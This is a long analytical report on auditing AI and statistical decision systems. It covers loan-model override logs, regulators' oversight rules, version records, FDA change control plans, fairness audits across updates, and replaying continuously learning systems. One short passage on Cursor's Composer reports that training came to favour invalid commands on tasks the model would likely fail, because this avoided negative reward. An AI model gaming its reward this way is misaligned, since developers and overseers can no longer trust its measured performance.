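### When overrides become training data

A firm that has logged thousands of expert corrections will want to train its next model on them. The result depends on what the model is trained to predict. If a lender trains it to predict officers' decisions, it will imitate the officers. If the lender trains it to predict default, the override log adds borrowers the old model would have refused, but only those an officer chose to approve.

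A model trained to imitate officers' decisions can learn the wrong thing even when the officers were right. The loan applicant's logged inputs include one missed payment, but the officer approved the loan because that record was wrong. A model trained on many such entries will give a single missed payment less weight, and will become more likely to approve people who really did miss one. To prevent this, the lender has to correct the input to zero, which it can do only if the officer wrote down her reason.

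The model can also learn the officers' prejudices. If officers accept excuses more readily from men and the inputs include occupation, the model could become lenient towards builders and strict towards nurses. The prejudice of some officers would then affect every applicant.

Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions using only information that the original algorithm also had. The less accurate judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that their other information mostly added noise. The more accurate judges did better than the model of theirs, because it lacked what they had learned from other sources. A firm that trains a model to imitate its best reviewers may therefore lose much of what makes their overrides valuable.

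Retraining also makes the log harder to use as evidence. Suppose the lender trains a new model on the overrides, and the override rate falls from 5% to 1%. The model may have learned to avoid its old mistakes, or it may have learned the officers' bias, which would also leave them with less to object to. An officer who knows that her decisions will train the model also has a reason to override strategically, for example to loosen a threshold she dislikes.

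To keep the log useful for both training and auditing, the lender should record which entries it used to train each version of the model and set aside a random share that it never trains on. An auditor can then compare a new model's decisions with officers' decisions that were not used to train it. The officers' decisions may still be biased, so the auditor also needs repayment outcomes and planted cases to judge whether they were right.

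### Human oversight and the doubts of financial regulators

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 takes effect on the same dates as the logging duties.

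Article 14 doesn't specifically require an override log, and a lender could try to comply by giving each officer a training course and a "reverse" button. Janssen considers Article 14 a stronger argument for detailed records than the logging duty in Article 12, because a firm can't use its records to prove effective oversight unless they show that someone was able to intervene. A log like the one for officer 17 would show that she had the authority, the documents and the time. It wouldn't be enough to show that officers notice errors, and a planted-error test is one of the few direct ways to do that.

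Some financial regulators doubt that a person can check every decision. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference in 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). She was talking about software that shops and trades by itself, not about loan officers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system internationally, thought keeping overall accountability was more important.

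The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, wants more human checks when banks use AI for credit assessments. Its head of digital finance said that people should check the results at many points along a chain of AI processes, not only at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects human oversight and also wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). It warned firms against adding such controls after deployment, which is good advice for override logs in particular, since nobody can go back and record what was on an officer's screen.

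Human review is still common. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026 had deployed AI agents. The firms used them mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These results describe only the firms that took part.

Breeden's concern is partly about arithmetic. An officer who spends six minutes on each file can review 80 in an eight-hour day, so a lender with 10,000 applications a day would need 125 officers. If it employs ten, each has less than 30 seconds per file, which is too short for a proper review. The lender would do better to have those ten officers examine 800 files properly, some chosen at random and others because the score is close to the threshold or the applicant disputes a fact. The other 9,200 applicants would get no human review at first, so they would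 need a quick way to ask for one.

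## Auditing models that are updated in versions

A lender that replaces its model once a year has one locked model in use at a time. An auditor can replay any past decision if the lender kept every version and can show which one made it. For that, the lender needs a version record with an entry for each release. Two entries for the loan model might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Version 12 | Version 13 |
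|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the released files | begins 7c1e | begins b09a |
| Training data | repayments to September 2024 | repayments to September 2025 |
| Defaulters among the 1,000 riskiest test borrowers | 500 | 510 |
| Refusal rates for women and men | 24% and 21% | 23% and 21% |
| Approval | head of credit risk, 9 January 2025 | head of credit risk, 8 January 2026 |
| In use from | 15 January 2025, 06:00 | 15 January 2026, 06:00 |
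| In use until | 15 January 2026, 06:00 | still in use |

The fingerprint should cover everything the lender released together, including the scoring software and the threshold, so that "version 12" always means the same rule.

The start and end times don't always show which version scored an applicant. The lender may install version 13 on one server after another, or try it on 5% of applicants first, so two people who apply in the same minute can be scored by different versions. Each log entry therefore has to include the version. If version 13 is faulty and the lender goes back to version 12 for a week, version 12 has two periods of use, and the record needs both.

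The auditor can also use the version record to check the log. If a log entry shows that version 13 scored someone on 5 January, either the lender used that version before anyone had approved it or the entry is wrong.

### A refusal on a version's last day

At 16:20 on 14 January 2026, a man applies for a loan. He earns $40,000, his debts take up 35% of his income, and he has missed one payment. Version 12 of the model scores him at 21.4%, and the system recommends refusal. The lender posts the refusal letter the next morning. A week later his sister applies with identical figures and gets a loan, and he complains that the lender refused him because he is a man.

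A complaints officer types the applicant's details into the current system, which returns a score of 19.8% and recommends approval, so the lender now seems to have broken its own rule. The date on the letter adds to the confusion, because version 13 was already in use when the lender posted it.

The auditor instead looks up when the system scored the brother and finds that version 12 was in use. She checks that the stored files match the fingerprint, replays the entry and gets 21.4%, as logged. She then scores the sister with version 12, which also gives 21.4%, and the brother with version 13, which gives 19.8%. The new release accounts for the whole difference between the siblings' scores.

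The lender therefore applied its stated rule. The man could still argue that it should have stopped using version 12 sooner, because its head of credit risk had approved version 13 six days before he applied. The lender could reply that it needed a week to install the new software safely, and that whenever it changes versions, some applicants will be scored just before the change. Either way, it can easily rescore everyone it refused after 8 January and invite those who would now pass to apply again.

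### Approving changes before they happen

A regulator that approves a product has to decide what happens when the maker changes it. Makers will put off improvements if every change needs a new application, but if no change needs one, the product in use may soon be very different from the one approved.

The FDA handles updates to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The maker describes its future changes when it first applies for permission to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

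A hypothetical company sells software that spots skin cancer in photographs of moles. The first part of its plan describes the changes it intends to make, which the FDA wants to be limited in number, specific and testable. The company plans to retrain the model on new photographs, accept photographs from a second make of camera, and add a model for a group of patients on whom it had too little data at first. These changes all keep the product within its intended use, whereas turning it into a test for a different disease would not.

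The company must also state how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether all customers will get the same ones. If the software adapts to each hospital's patients, "version 4" is a different model in every hospital, so the version record needs an entry for each hospital.

The second part, the method, covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it to users. The company has to set the pass mark in advance, such as finding at least 92% of the cancers in a set of new photographs without raising more false alarms than before. It must keep the test photographs out of the training data and should generally get them from different clinics.

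The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, and how the changes affect one another. For example, if most of the new training photographs come from the second camera, the retrained model could get worse at reading photographs from the first, even if neither the new camera nor the retraining would cause trouble by itself.

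If the retrained model finds 94% of the cancers and does not raise more false alarms, the company can release it, update the labelling and document the change. If the model finds only 90%, the company must record the failure and keep the old version in use. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted batch of files. If the company releases the failed model anyway, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could ask a court to stop sales or seize the stock.

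The company had to choose the pass mark before it knew how the new model would perform, which helps an auditor. The main weakness is that the company does the testing itself. The FDA assesses the method beforehand and doesn't intend to re-examine changes made using that method, even when the company later applies to make other changes. If the company mislabels its test photographs, a worse model could reach patients before anyone at the agency sees the results.

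### Substantial changes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe such changes in detail, along with the technical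 measures that will keep the system compliant.

The lender doesn't need a new assessment for its January retraining if it planned the retraining in the first one. It does need a new assessment if it starts using the loan model to screen tenants, because that changes the model's purpose. Adding applicants' phone records as an unplanned input is harder to classify, because the need for a new assessment depends on whether the input affects compliance, for instance with the rules on data quality.

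The EU AI Act lets a lender that builds its own credit-scoring system carry out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to approve the list of planned changes. An FDA reviewer could reject an entry such as "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" as too vague, but a lender in the EU could rely on the same entry until a market surveillance authority objected, perhaps years later.

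### How bank supervisors treat model changes

In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on banks' models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance has no separate procedure for approving changes. Under it, how often and how thoroughly a bank validates a model should depend on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new text sets no interval.

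Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The agencies accept that a bank may have to use a model before validating it because of an urgent business need. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, and the agencies say it should hold enough information to understand the risks. They don't list the fields it should contain, so a bank could follow the guidance without recording when each version went into and out of use.

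The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also leaves out several kinds of software:

- simple arithmetic, such as a calculation in a spreadsheet
- rule-based programs with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them
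- generative AI, including language models
- AI agents

The loan formula is probably covered, because the lender derived it statistically, though it has only four parameters and the agencies define a model as a "complex" method. The rule that lowers the threshold to 15% after $2 million of lending is probably not covered. A language model that reads covering letters is definitely not covered, although it is the part of the system most likely to change without the lender's knowledge. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

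Canada's approach is stricter. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks and insurers. Under the guideline, a change to a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting operational components should lead to a review by people independent of the model's developers. In a letter published with the guideline, OSFI adds that institutions should get approval before implementing a change. The guideline applies the same principles to generative AI as to other models.

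For every model with more than negligible risk, OSFI expects the inventory to include the version, the date it went into use, the reviewer, the approver, the data sources and the known limitations. An auditor could find most of the loan model's version record there. But the auditor couldn't tell from the date alone which version made a decision on the day of a release, and the list doesn't include the date a version went out of use. OSFI also expects institutions to keep retired models and their documentation, but lets them choose for how long. A lender that kept them for one year couldn't produce them for an applicant who complained after two.

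Banks asked how to get approval for changes to a model that keeps learning. OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, so a bank with loose criteria will rarely need an approval.

### Small losses that add up

A model can get much worse over a series of updates even if every approval follows the rules. Suppose the loan model predicts correctly for 90% of test borrowers, and the lender approves any new version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last. Version 2 may score 89%, version 3 88%, and after ten approvals the model may be down to 80%.

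If the lender compares each new version with the original instead, accuracy can't fall below 89%. But if version 5 reached 94%, version 6 could drop to 89% and still pass. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent one.

To make this comparison, the lender has to run the original model on today's test borrowers, because its old score of 90% may be out of date. In a recession, the original model might get only 84% right, and a new version that gets 86% would be an improvement. This is a good reason to keep retired models even when nobody disputes their decisions. The lender also needs a fixed minimum score, because a model that gets 70% right may be too poor to use even if the original would now do worse.

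Overall accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy for one group falls. If half the borrowers are women, it stays at 90% when accuracy rises to 94% for men and falls to 86% for women. The lender therefore has to make both comparisons for each group.

A bad version can pass a test by chance. Suppose a new model is really two points worse than the last one, and the lender tests both on the same 1,000 borrowers. If the models disagree about 60 of them, the measured difference will typically be off by about 0.8 points. The new model then has roughly a 10% chance of appearing no more than one point worse, which is enough to pass. A developer who submits ten such models has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. An auditor can count the earlier attempts from the record of rejected models.

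The statisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated series of approvals for updates to medical software. They borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was tested against. In their simulations, accuracy regularly declined under simple approval rules that didn't control the rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that did control it limited bad updates without blocking many good ones. Their guarantees depend on the patients and the source of the data staying the same, and a lender going into a recession couldn't count on similar stability.

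The same decline could spread from one company's device to another's. Many American makers get permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application, other makers can use that version for comparison, so the standard can change after a review.

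### Fairness when the next model is not yet known

A thorough audit can take months, as Ajarra and Basu note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), and a lender sometimes wants to replace its model before the audit ends. An earlier method allowed updates during an audit only if the model kept its answers on a chosen set of cases, but those answers determined the model so closely that the owner could hardly change it. Ajarra and Basu instead ask which updates would leave a measure of fairness unchanged.

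They focus on statistical parity, which compares how often two groups get a favourable result. If a lender approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

The auditor receives a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, but doesn't need to know what kind of model made them. The owner tells the auditor which family the next model will come from, for example all decision trees with up to 20 branches. In a "weak" audit, the auditor estimates the current gap and looks for one model in the family whose gap is as close to it as possible. In a "strong" audit, the auditor looks for every model in the family whose gap is within a chosen tolerance of the current one, and the owner can pick any of them.

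For a family of N models, the number of cases that is enough for a weak audit is on the order of

(18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

where ε is the error the auditor will accept and δ is the probability of a larger one. With 1,000 possible models, an error of five percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this comes to about 86,000 cases. A million possible models would need about 136,000, so a much larger family costs relatively little. Precision costs far more, since an error of one point would take 25 times as many cases. These are guarantees for the worst case, and an auditor may often manage with fewer.

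The formula doesn't work for a family with infinitely many models, such as all the straight lines that could separate approved from refused applicants on a chart of two inputs. Researchers usually measure the flexibility of such a family by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases that its models can sort in every possible way. Straight lines can sort a set of three applicants in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

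Ajarra and Basu count fewer possibilities, because many ways of sorting people produce the same gap. With two women and one man, for example, the share of women approved can be 0, ½ or 1, and the share of men 0 or 1. Refusing everyone and approving everyone both give a gap of zero. If it matters which group does better, the eight ways of sorting the three applicants produce only five different gaps. The new measure, the "SP dimension", is the base-2 logarithm of 5 in this example, or about 2.3.

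The number of cases an auditor needs grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension, and it quadruples when the acceptable error is halved. It also depends on the balance between the groups. By Ajarra and Basu's upper bound, a sample that is 90% men and 10% women has to be about 2.8 times as large as an evenly split one. If the family has an infinite VC dimension, as neural networks of unlimited size do, no number of cases is enough. Real networks have a limited size, but a lender that promises only "some kind of neural network" still gives the auditor very little information.

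Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and on a dataset of students' school performance. The original model was a simple statistical formula similar to the lender's, and the updates replaced it with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. Both errors exceed the half-point tolerance, although Ajarra and Basu report that the method stayed within it. The experiments used a limited number of models drawn from each family, because searching an infinite family is generally impractical.

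A lender that updates its model in versions can usually make the audit easier by finishing the new model and having the auditor test that one. The auditor needs only about 770 men and 770 women to measure a single model's gap to within five points. Ajarra and Basu's method is more useful when an auditor has to approve a whole range of updates in advance, as in a change plan. Even then, it shows only that the gap will stay roughly the same. If the current model has an unlawful gap of 10 points, every model on the auditor's list will have about that gap too.

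### Changes made by a supplier

All of this assumes that the lender knows when its model changes, but a lender that rents its model may not. The supplier can retrain the model, alter its hidden instructions, add a filter or move it to different chips without changing the product name. The lender's version record would then show one model in use all year when there were several.

The US agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data and method, but they still expect banks to validate the product and compare its results with real outcomes. In Canada, banks asked for a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after they went live. OSFI refused, though a bank may make exceptions for limited uses. It also made no allowance for suppliers that won't provide documentation. This puts pressure on banks to negotiate better contracts, but a small lender has little influence over a large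 AI company.

The contract should require notice of every change, a separate name for each version, and continued access to old versions for as long as applicants can complain. The lender can also test for changes itself. If the rented model is a formula that returns a credit score, the lender can send it the same 50 invented applications every morning. Any difference in a score, even in the last decimal place, means something has changed.

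A language model's answers to the same input can vary even when the model has not changed, so the lender needs a statistical test. Suppose thousands of runs have shown that the model recommends refusal for one borderline covering letter 60% of the time, and the lender sends that letter 100 times a day. If the model has not changed, it will recommend refusal between 50 and 70 times on about 97% of days. If the count reaches 78, the model has almost certainly changed. An alarm set for counts outside 50 to 70 would go off by mistake about 12 times a year, so the lender should repeat the test before calling the supplier.

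Smaller changes take longer to find. If the true refusal rate rises from 60% to 65%, the daily test will usually miss it, but ten days of combined results will probably reveal it. The lender should use borderline letters, since a model that refuses a hopeless applicant every time may still do so after a major update. It should also send pairs of letters that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, because an update could change how the model treats women while leaving the overall refusal rate at 60%.

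When a test finds a change, the lender still has to work out which decisions it affected. If Monday morning's test was normal and Tuesday morning's was not, a large change probably happened in between, and the lender can mark every application from those 24 hours as scored by an unknown version. With weekly tests, it would have to mark a week of applications. Unless the supplier kept a copy of the old model, the lender can no longer find out how Monday's applicants would have fared with a different letter.

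## Reconstructing past decisions of a continuously learning system

A version record works because the lender replaces its model at identifiable moments. A model that changes after every case has no releases to record, and the parameters behind a disputed decision may have existed for less than a second. An auditor can replay the decision only if the lender saved those parameters or kept enough information to recalculate them.

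### How one default changes the next decision

An invented model with a single parameter shows the problem. It estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, so a high score is good here, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.52:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × x))

The input x is 1 for every applicant, so the model can't tell them apart. The weight w starts at 0.1. Each time the lender learns how a loan turned out, the software adjusts the weight:

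new w = w + 0.5 × (y − p) × x

Here y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if she defaulted, so y − p is the error in the model's current score. The learning rate, 0.5, determines how far the weight moves for a given error.

The first applicant scores 0.525, and the lender approves her loan. Then an earlier borrower defaults. The error is −0.525, so the weight falls by 0.262, to −0.162. The next applicant is identical to the first but scores 0.459, and the lender refuses him.

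If the applicant complains, an auditor who uses the documented weight of 0.1 will calculate a score of 0.525 and conclude that the lender broke its own rule. An auditor who opens the live model a week later will find yet another weight, which won't help either. The lender can still claim to have followed one rule for everybody if its announced rule includes the formula for adjusting the weight, but to prove this it has to show that the weight was −0.162 when he applied.

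### The same outcomes in a different order

Suppose the lender hands over its code, the starting weight and a list of every outcome the model learned from. The list contains one repayment and one default, with no record of which came first.

| | Repayment, then default | Default, then repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Weight after the first outcome | 0.338 | −0.162 |
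| Weight after the second outcome | 0.046 | 0.108 |
| Next applicant's score | 0.511 | 0.527 |
| Decision | refuse | approve |

The results differ because the size of each adjustment depends on the score at the time. After the repayment the score is 0.584, so the default is a larger error than it would have been at the start and lowers the weight by 0.292 instead of 0.262. An auditor therefore cannot reconstruct the decision from the code, starting parameters and an unordered dataset alone.

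Even the order may not be enough if several computers train the model at once. If one computer processes the repayment while another processes the default, both may start from the weight of 0.1. The combined adjustments leave a weight of 0.075 and a score of 0.519, a narrow refusal. The lender therefore also has to record which weight each adjustment started from.

The order of training examples matters for only some kinds of learning. It generally matters for methods that adjust parameters step by step, including the usual ways of training neural networks. It wouldn't matter if the score were just the share of past borrowers who repaid, because one repayment and one default would give 50% in either order.

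The example exaggerates the effect, because real systems usually have much lower learning rates. At a rate of 0.001, swapping the order of one repayment and one default would change the next score by less than a ten-millionth. Order still matters when similar outcomes arrive together. At that rate, 1,000 repayments followed by 1,000 defaults leave a score of about 0.49, and the reverse order leaves about 0.54. A lender that enters all its defaults at the end of the month could easily produce this pattern.

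### Saving the model or replaying the events

Suppose the model has a million parameters of four bytes each, makes a million decisions a day and changes after each one. The lender could save a complete 4-megabyte copy every time, which would take up 4 terabytes a day, or about 1,500 terabytes a year. An auditor could then load the copy that was in use at the time of a decision and score the applicant again, without repeating any of the learning.

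The lender could instead save one copy a day and keep an ordered log of everything that happens afterwards. At a kilobyte per decision, the log takes up about 1 gigabyte a day. The auditor loads the day's copy and repeats each update until she reaches the disputed decision. If an update takes a millisecond, she needs about 17 minutes to reach the last decision of the day.

The log has to combine decisions and updates in a single sequence. For the one-parameter model, it might begin like this:

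| Entry | Event | Weight afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score an applicant | 0.100 | 0.525, approve |
| 2 | learn from a default | −0.162 | |
| 3 | score an applicant | −0.162 | 0.459, refuse |
| 4 | learn from a repayment | 0.108 | |
| 5 | score an applicant | 0.108 | 0.527, approve |

Log entries need sequence numbers as well as timestamps. A system that makes a million decisions a day makes one every 86 milliseconds on average, so if the clocks on two servers differ by a tenth of a second, the timestamps can put events in the wrong order.

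An ordered log takes much less storage than a full set of copies, but one missing update makes every weight calculated after it that day wrong. The auditor also has to reproduce each calculation exactly, which rounding differences can prevent, as they can when she retrains a large model. She can check her work by comparing each replayed score with the logged one, and the first mismatch will show roughly where the problem started. Her parameters at the end of the day should also match the next saved copy.

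Between these extremes, the lender could save a copy of the model after every 1,000 decisions, so that the auditor never has to repeat more than 1,000 updates, or it could save only the parameters that changed. If each case changes 1,000 parameters, storing a value and a position for each takes 8 kilobytes per case.

| What the lender saves, besides a log entry per decision | Storage per day | Updates to repeat |
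|---|---|---|
| A full copy after every decision | about 4 TB | none |
| One full copy a day | about 1 GB | up to a million |
| A full copy after every 1,000 decisions | about 5 GB | up to 1,000 |
| Each changed parameter, and one full copy a day | about 9 GB | none |

For a model of this size, saving a copy after every 1,000 decisions is probably the best choice, because storing 5 gigabytes a day costs very little and small errors have little time to build up between copies.

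Deleting data also does less damage to saved copies than to a log. Suppose a borrower asks the lender to erase her data, and the lender removes her default from the ordered log. The auditor can then no longer calculate any of the weights between that default and the next saved copy. If the lender had saved the changes to the parameters, it could delete her name and inputs and keep those changes. In the one-parameter model, a fall in the weight would still reveal that somebody had defaulted, so it would be safer to store the combined change from a large group of borrowers.

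### A recommender that updates every minute

Large recommendation systems are harder to reconstruct because their models are bigger and several processes change them at once. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a real-time recommendation system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built and used in BytePlus Recommend. ByteDance may have changed the design since then.

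Monolith's models have two kinds of parameters. Each user and each item, such as a video, has its own list of numbers, called sparse parameters. The dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that processes those lists. ByteDance sent newly changed sparse parameters to the computers that served users about once a minute, but updated the dense ones only once a day, when traffic was lowest. An afternoon recommendation could therefore come from sparse parameters a minute old and dense parameters from the night before, so no single version number describes the model that produced it.

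The order of learning is also hard to recover. Records of users' actions and of the model's inputs at the time of each recommendation reached the training system in no guaranteed order, so the software paired them using a unique key. Some people bought an item days after seeing it. Sorting a log of users' actions by time would therefore not reveal the order in which the model learned from them.

A replay would also have to reproduce which data the software trained on and which parameters it kept. The software trained on only a sample of the many cases in which users ignored an item. It used a partly random filter to select which users and items got their own parameters, and it deleted those parameters after a period of inactivity.

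Equipment failures are another source of error. ByteDance saved a copy of the training parameters once a day, so when a machine failed, its part of the model reverted to the last copy. Liu and colleagues calculated that with 1,000 machines and a daily failure rate of 0.01%, one would fail every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 of them. They found that such losses hardly affected the quality of recommendations. But an auditor who replayed the whole log without knowing about the failure would reconstruct a model containing updates that the real one had lost.

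Keeping the changed parameters avoids most of these difficulties, because the auditor doesn't have to repeat the learning. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the parameters for 100,000 users and items change in a minute, and at 4 kilobytes each the system sends out about 400 megabytes. Keeping all of these updates would take about 576 gigabytes a day, while saving a complete 3-terabyte model every minute would take more than 4,000 terabytes a day. The updates and one complete copy a month would come to about 20 terabytes a month, plus the daily dense parameters. ByteDance already had to produce the updates to run the service, so keeping them would mainly require extra storage.

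A regulator could also reduce the burden by asking a company to update its model less often, though this would make the recommendations somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues tested a model on a week of public data about clicks on advertisements. It ranked a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click 79.66% of the time with updates every five hours, and 79.80% of the time with updates every half hour. Giving up learning in use altogether would have hurt ByteDance's results far more. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, learning in use improved the same measure by 14 to 18% compared with ordinary batch training.

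### Several releases a day at Cursor

The code editor Cursor updates its models less often than ByteDance did, which makes them much easier to audit. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. Making a suggestion therefore earns more on average than showing nothing only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

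This method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took an hour and a half to two hours. The company uses a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, it could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. It runs a set of tests on each version before releasing it.

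This is rapid versioned updating, and Cursor could number and save each release as a separate model. One release every hour and a half would produce 16 copies of Tab a day. If each took up 20 gigabytes (an invented figure), a day's copies would need 320 gigabytes, less than the 400 gigabytes needed to log 400 million requests at a kilobyte each. The storage needed for copies depends on how often the model changes, so a busy service with few updates can keep them all. But Cursor may have little commercial reason to save old copies, because its method learns best from the newest copy's results.

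The training program can change along with the model. Cursor at first excluded cases from the training data for its Composer model if the model had issued an invalid command. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks the model was likely to fail, because these avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those cases as failures. An auditor who replayed the earlier period with the corrected program would get the wrong model. The log must therefore record which training program was used at each step and which cases it excluded.

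### Fixed parameters and a changing memory

A system's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read covering letters. Before the model reads a letter, the software searches a folder of guidance notes and adds the two most relevant ones to the model's instructions. On Monday the model recommends approving an applicant. On Tuesday an officer adds a note saying that applicants often wrongly blame the bank for missed payments. On Wednesday, with that note in its instructions, the model recommends refusing someone who sent an identical letter. An auditor who checked only the digital fingerprint of the parameters would find the same one on both days and conclude that nothing had changed.

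The simplest remedy is to log the exact text the model received. Two 2-kilobyte notes add only 4 kilobytes to each log entry. If the auditor also wants to know whether the search missed a more relevant note, or whether somebody had deleted one that morning, she needs a dated history of the whole folder and the version of the search software. Adding a note can also affect a decision indirectly, by pushing another note out of the top two.

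ActiveGraph, Nakajima's software for AI agents, records every change to an agent's memory and rules as an event in an ordered log, and calculates the current memory from that log. Each item in memory references the event that produced it, so an auditor can trace a conclusion back to a document and a particular response from the model. Many other agents keep summaries of past work and search them by similarity, which loses detail.

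ActiveGraph can also branch a past run at any event. If the disputed note arrived at step 150 of a 200-step run, an auditor could reuse the stored responses for the first 149 steps, leave out the note and let the agent continue. From that point the software calls the model again, and its responses can vary, so the auditor would have to run both versions repeatedly before blaming the note for the refusal. Nakajima presents a design and a demonstration but doesn't test whether the records help auditors reach correct conclusions.

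### How much storage can solve

Kroll and colleagues argue against relying on transparency partly because any disclosure of a constantly changing rule is immediately out of date. They add that even someone with the code and the data can't reproduce or predict such a system's behaviour without knowing exactly how and when it interacted with its environment.

Stored records overcome this objection for past decisions. The weight of −0.162 is obsolete for the next applicant, but the refused man needs it to challenge his refusal. Kroll and colleagues themselves propose something similar, with designers treating every interaction with the environment as an explicit input and publishing cryptographic commitments to those inputs. A lender could also commit to the model's parameters after each update. Each commitment would be a 32-byte fingerprint, so a million updates a day would add only 32 megabytes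 of data daily.

An auditor who knows today's weight can calculate what it will be after either a default or a repayment. But the next 20 outcomes could arrive in more than a million different sequences, and the auditor can't predict from past records which one will occur.

The argument is also strongest for systems that actually change after every query. A disclosed Monolith model would have been out of date within about a minute. Someone studying a released copy of Tab would have had an hour or two before the next version came out, and could have kept testing the saved copy indefinitely.

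Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that web search and online advertising companies store enough information for an audit, and suggest that new laws or regulations could require them to. They accept that the costs could become quite large, and say that whether to require storage should depend on whether the benefits justify the costs. As a precedent, they cite the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

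The comparison shows that lawmakers will impose heavy record-keeping when they think the stakes are high enough, but not that storage would be affordable here. The $400 trillion is the value of the contracts, not the number of records, and a single swap can be worth millions while a single search result earns very little. A swap record, like an entry in a decision log, also leaves out the state of the software that recommended the trade. Storing that state is the expensive part for a continuously learning system.

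Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to store all the components of an algorithm, including the training data. A lender could comply with a law requiring this by keeping every repayment and default in a file sorted by surname, but no one could reconstruct its decisions from that file. The law would have to require companies to store either the parameters in use at each decision or everything needed to recalculate them, including the order of the updates. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically require either.

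Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that a court could order storage during a discrimination case, though they call this an unusual and aggressive step. The order would come too late for the refused applicant, because a court can't recover a weight that the lender never saved. The records would still be useful if the lender treated later applicants the same way.

### The European Commission's order to X

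On 17 January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to preserve records of changes to its algorithms, asked for internal documentation on X's recommender systems, and sought access to some of the technical interfaces that X sells to outside developers (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). The Commission had been investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, since December 2023.

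According to the terms published by EU Reporter, X had until 15 February to provide the documentation, including any on recent changes. The retention order required it to keep internal documents and information about future changes to the "design and functioning" of its recommender algorithms from 17 January to 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner.

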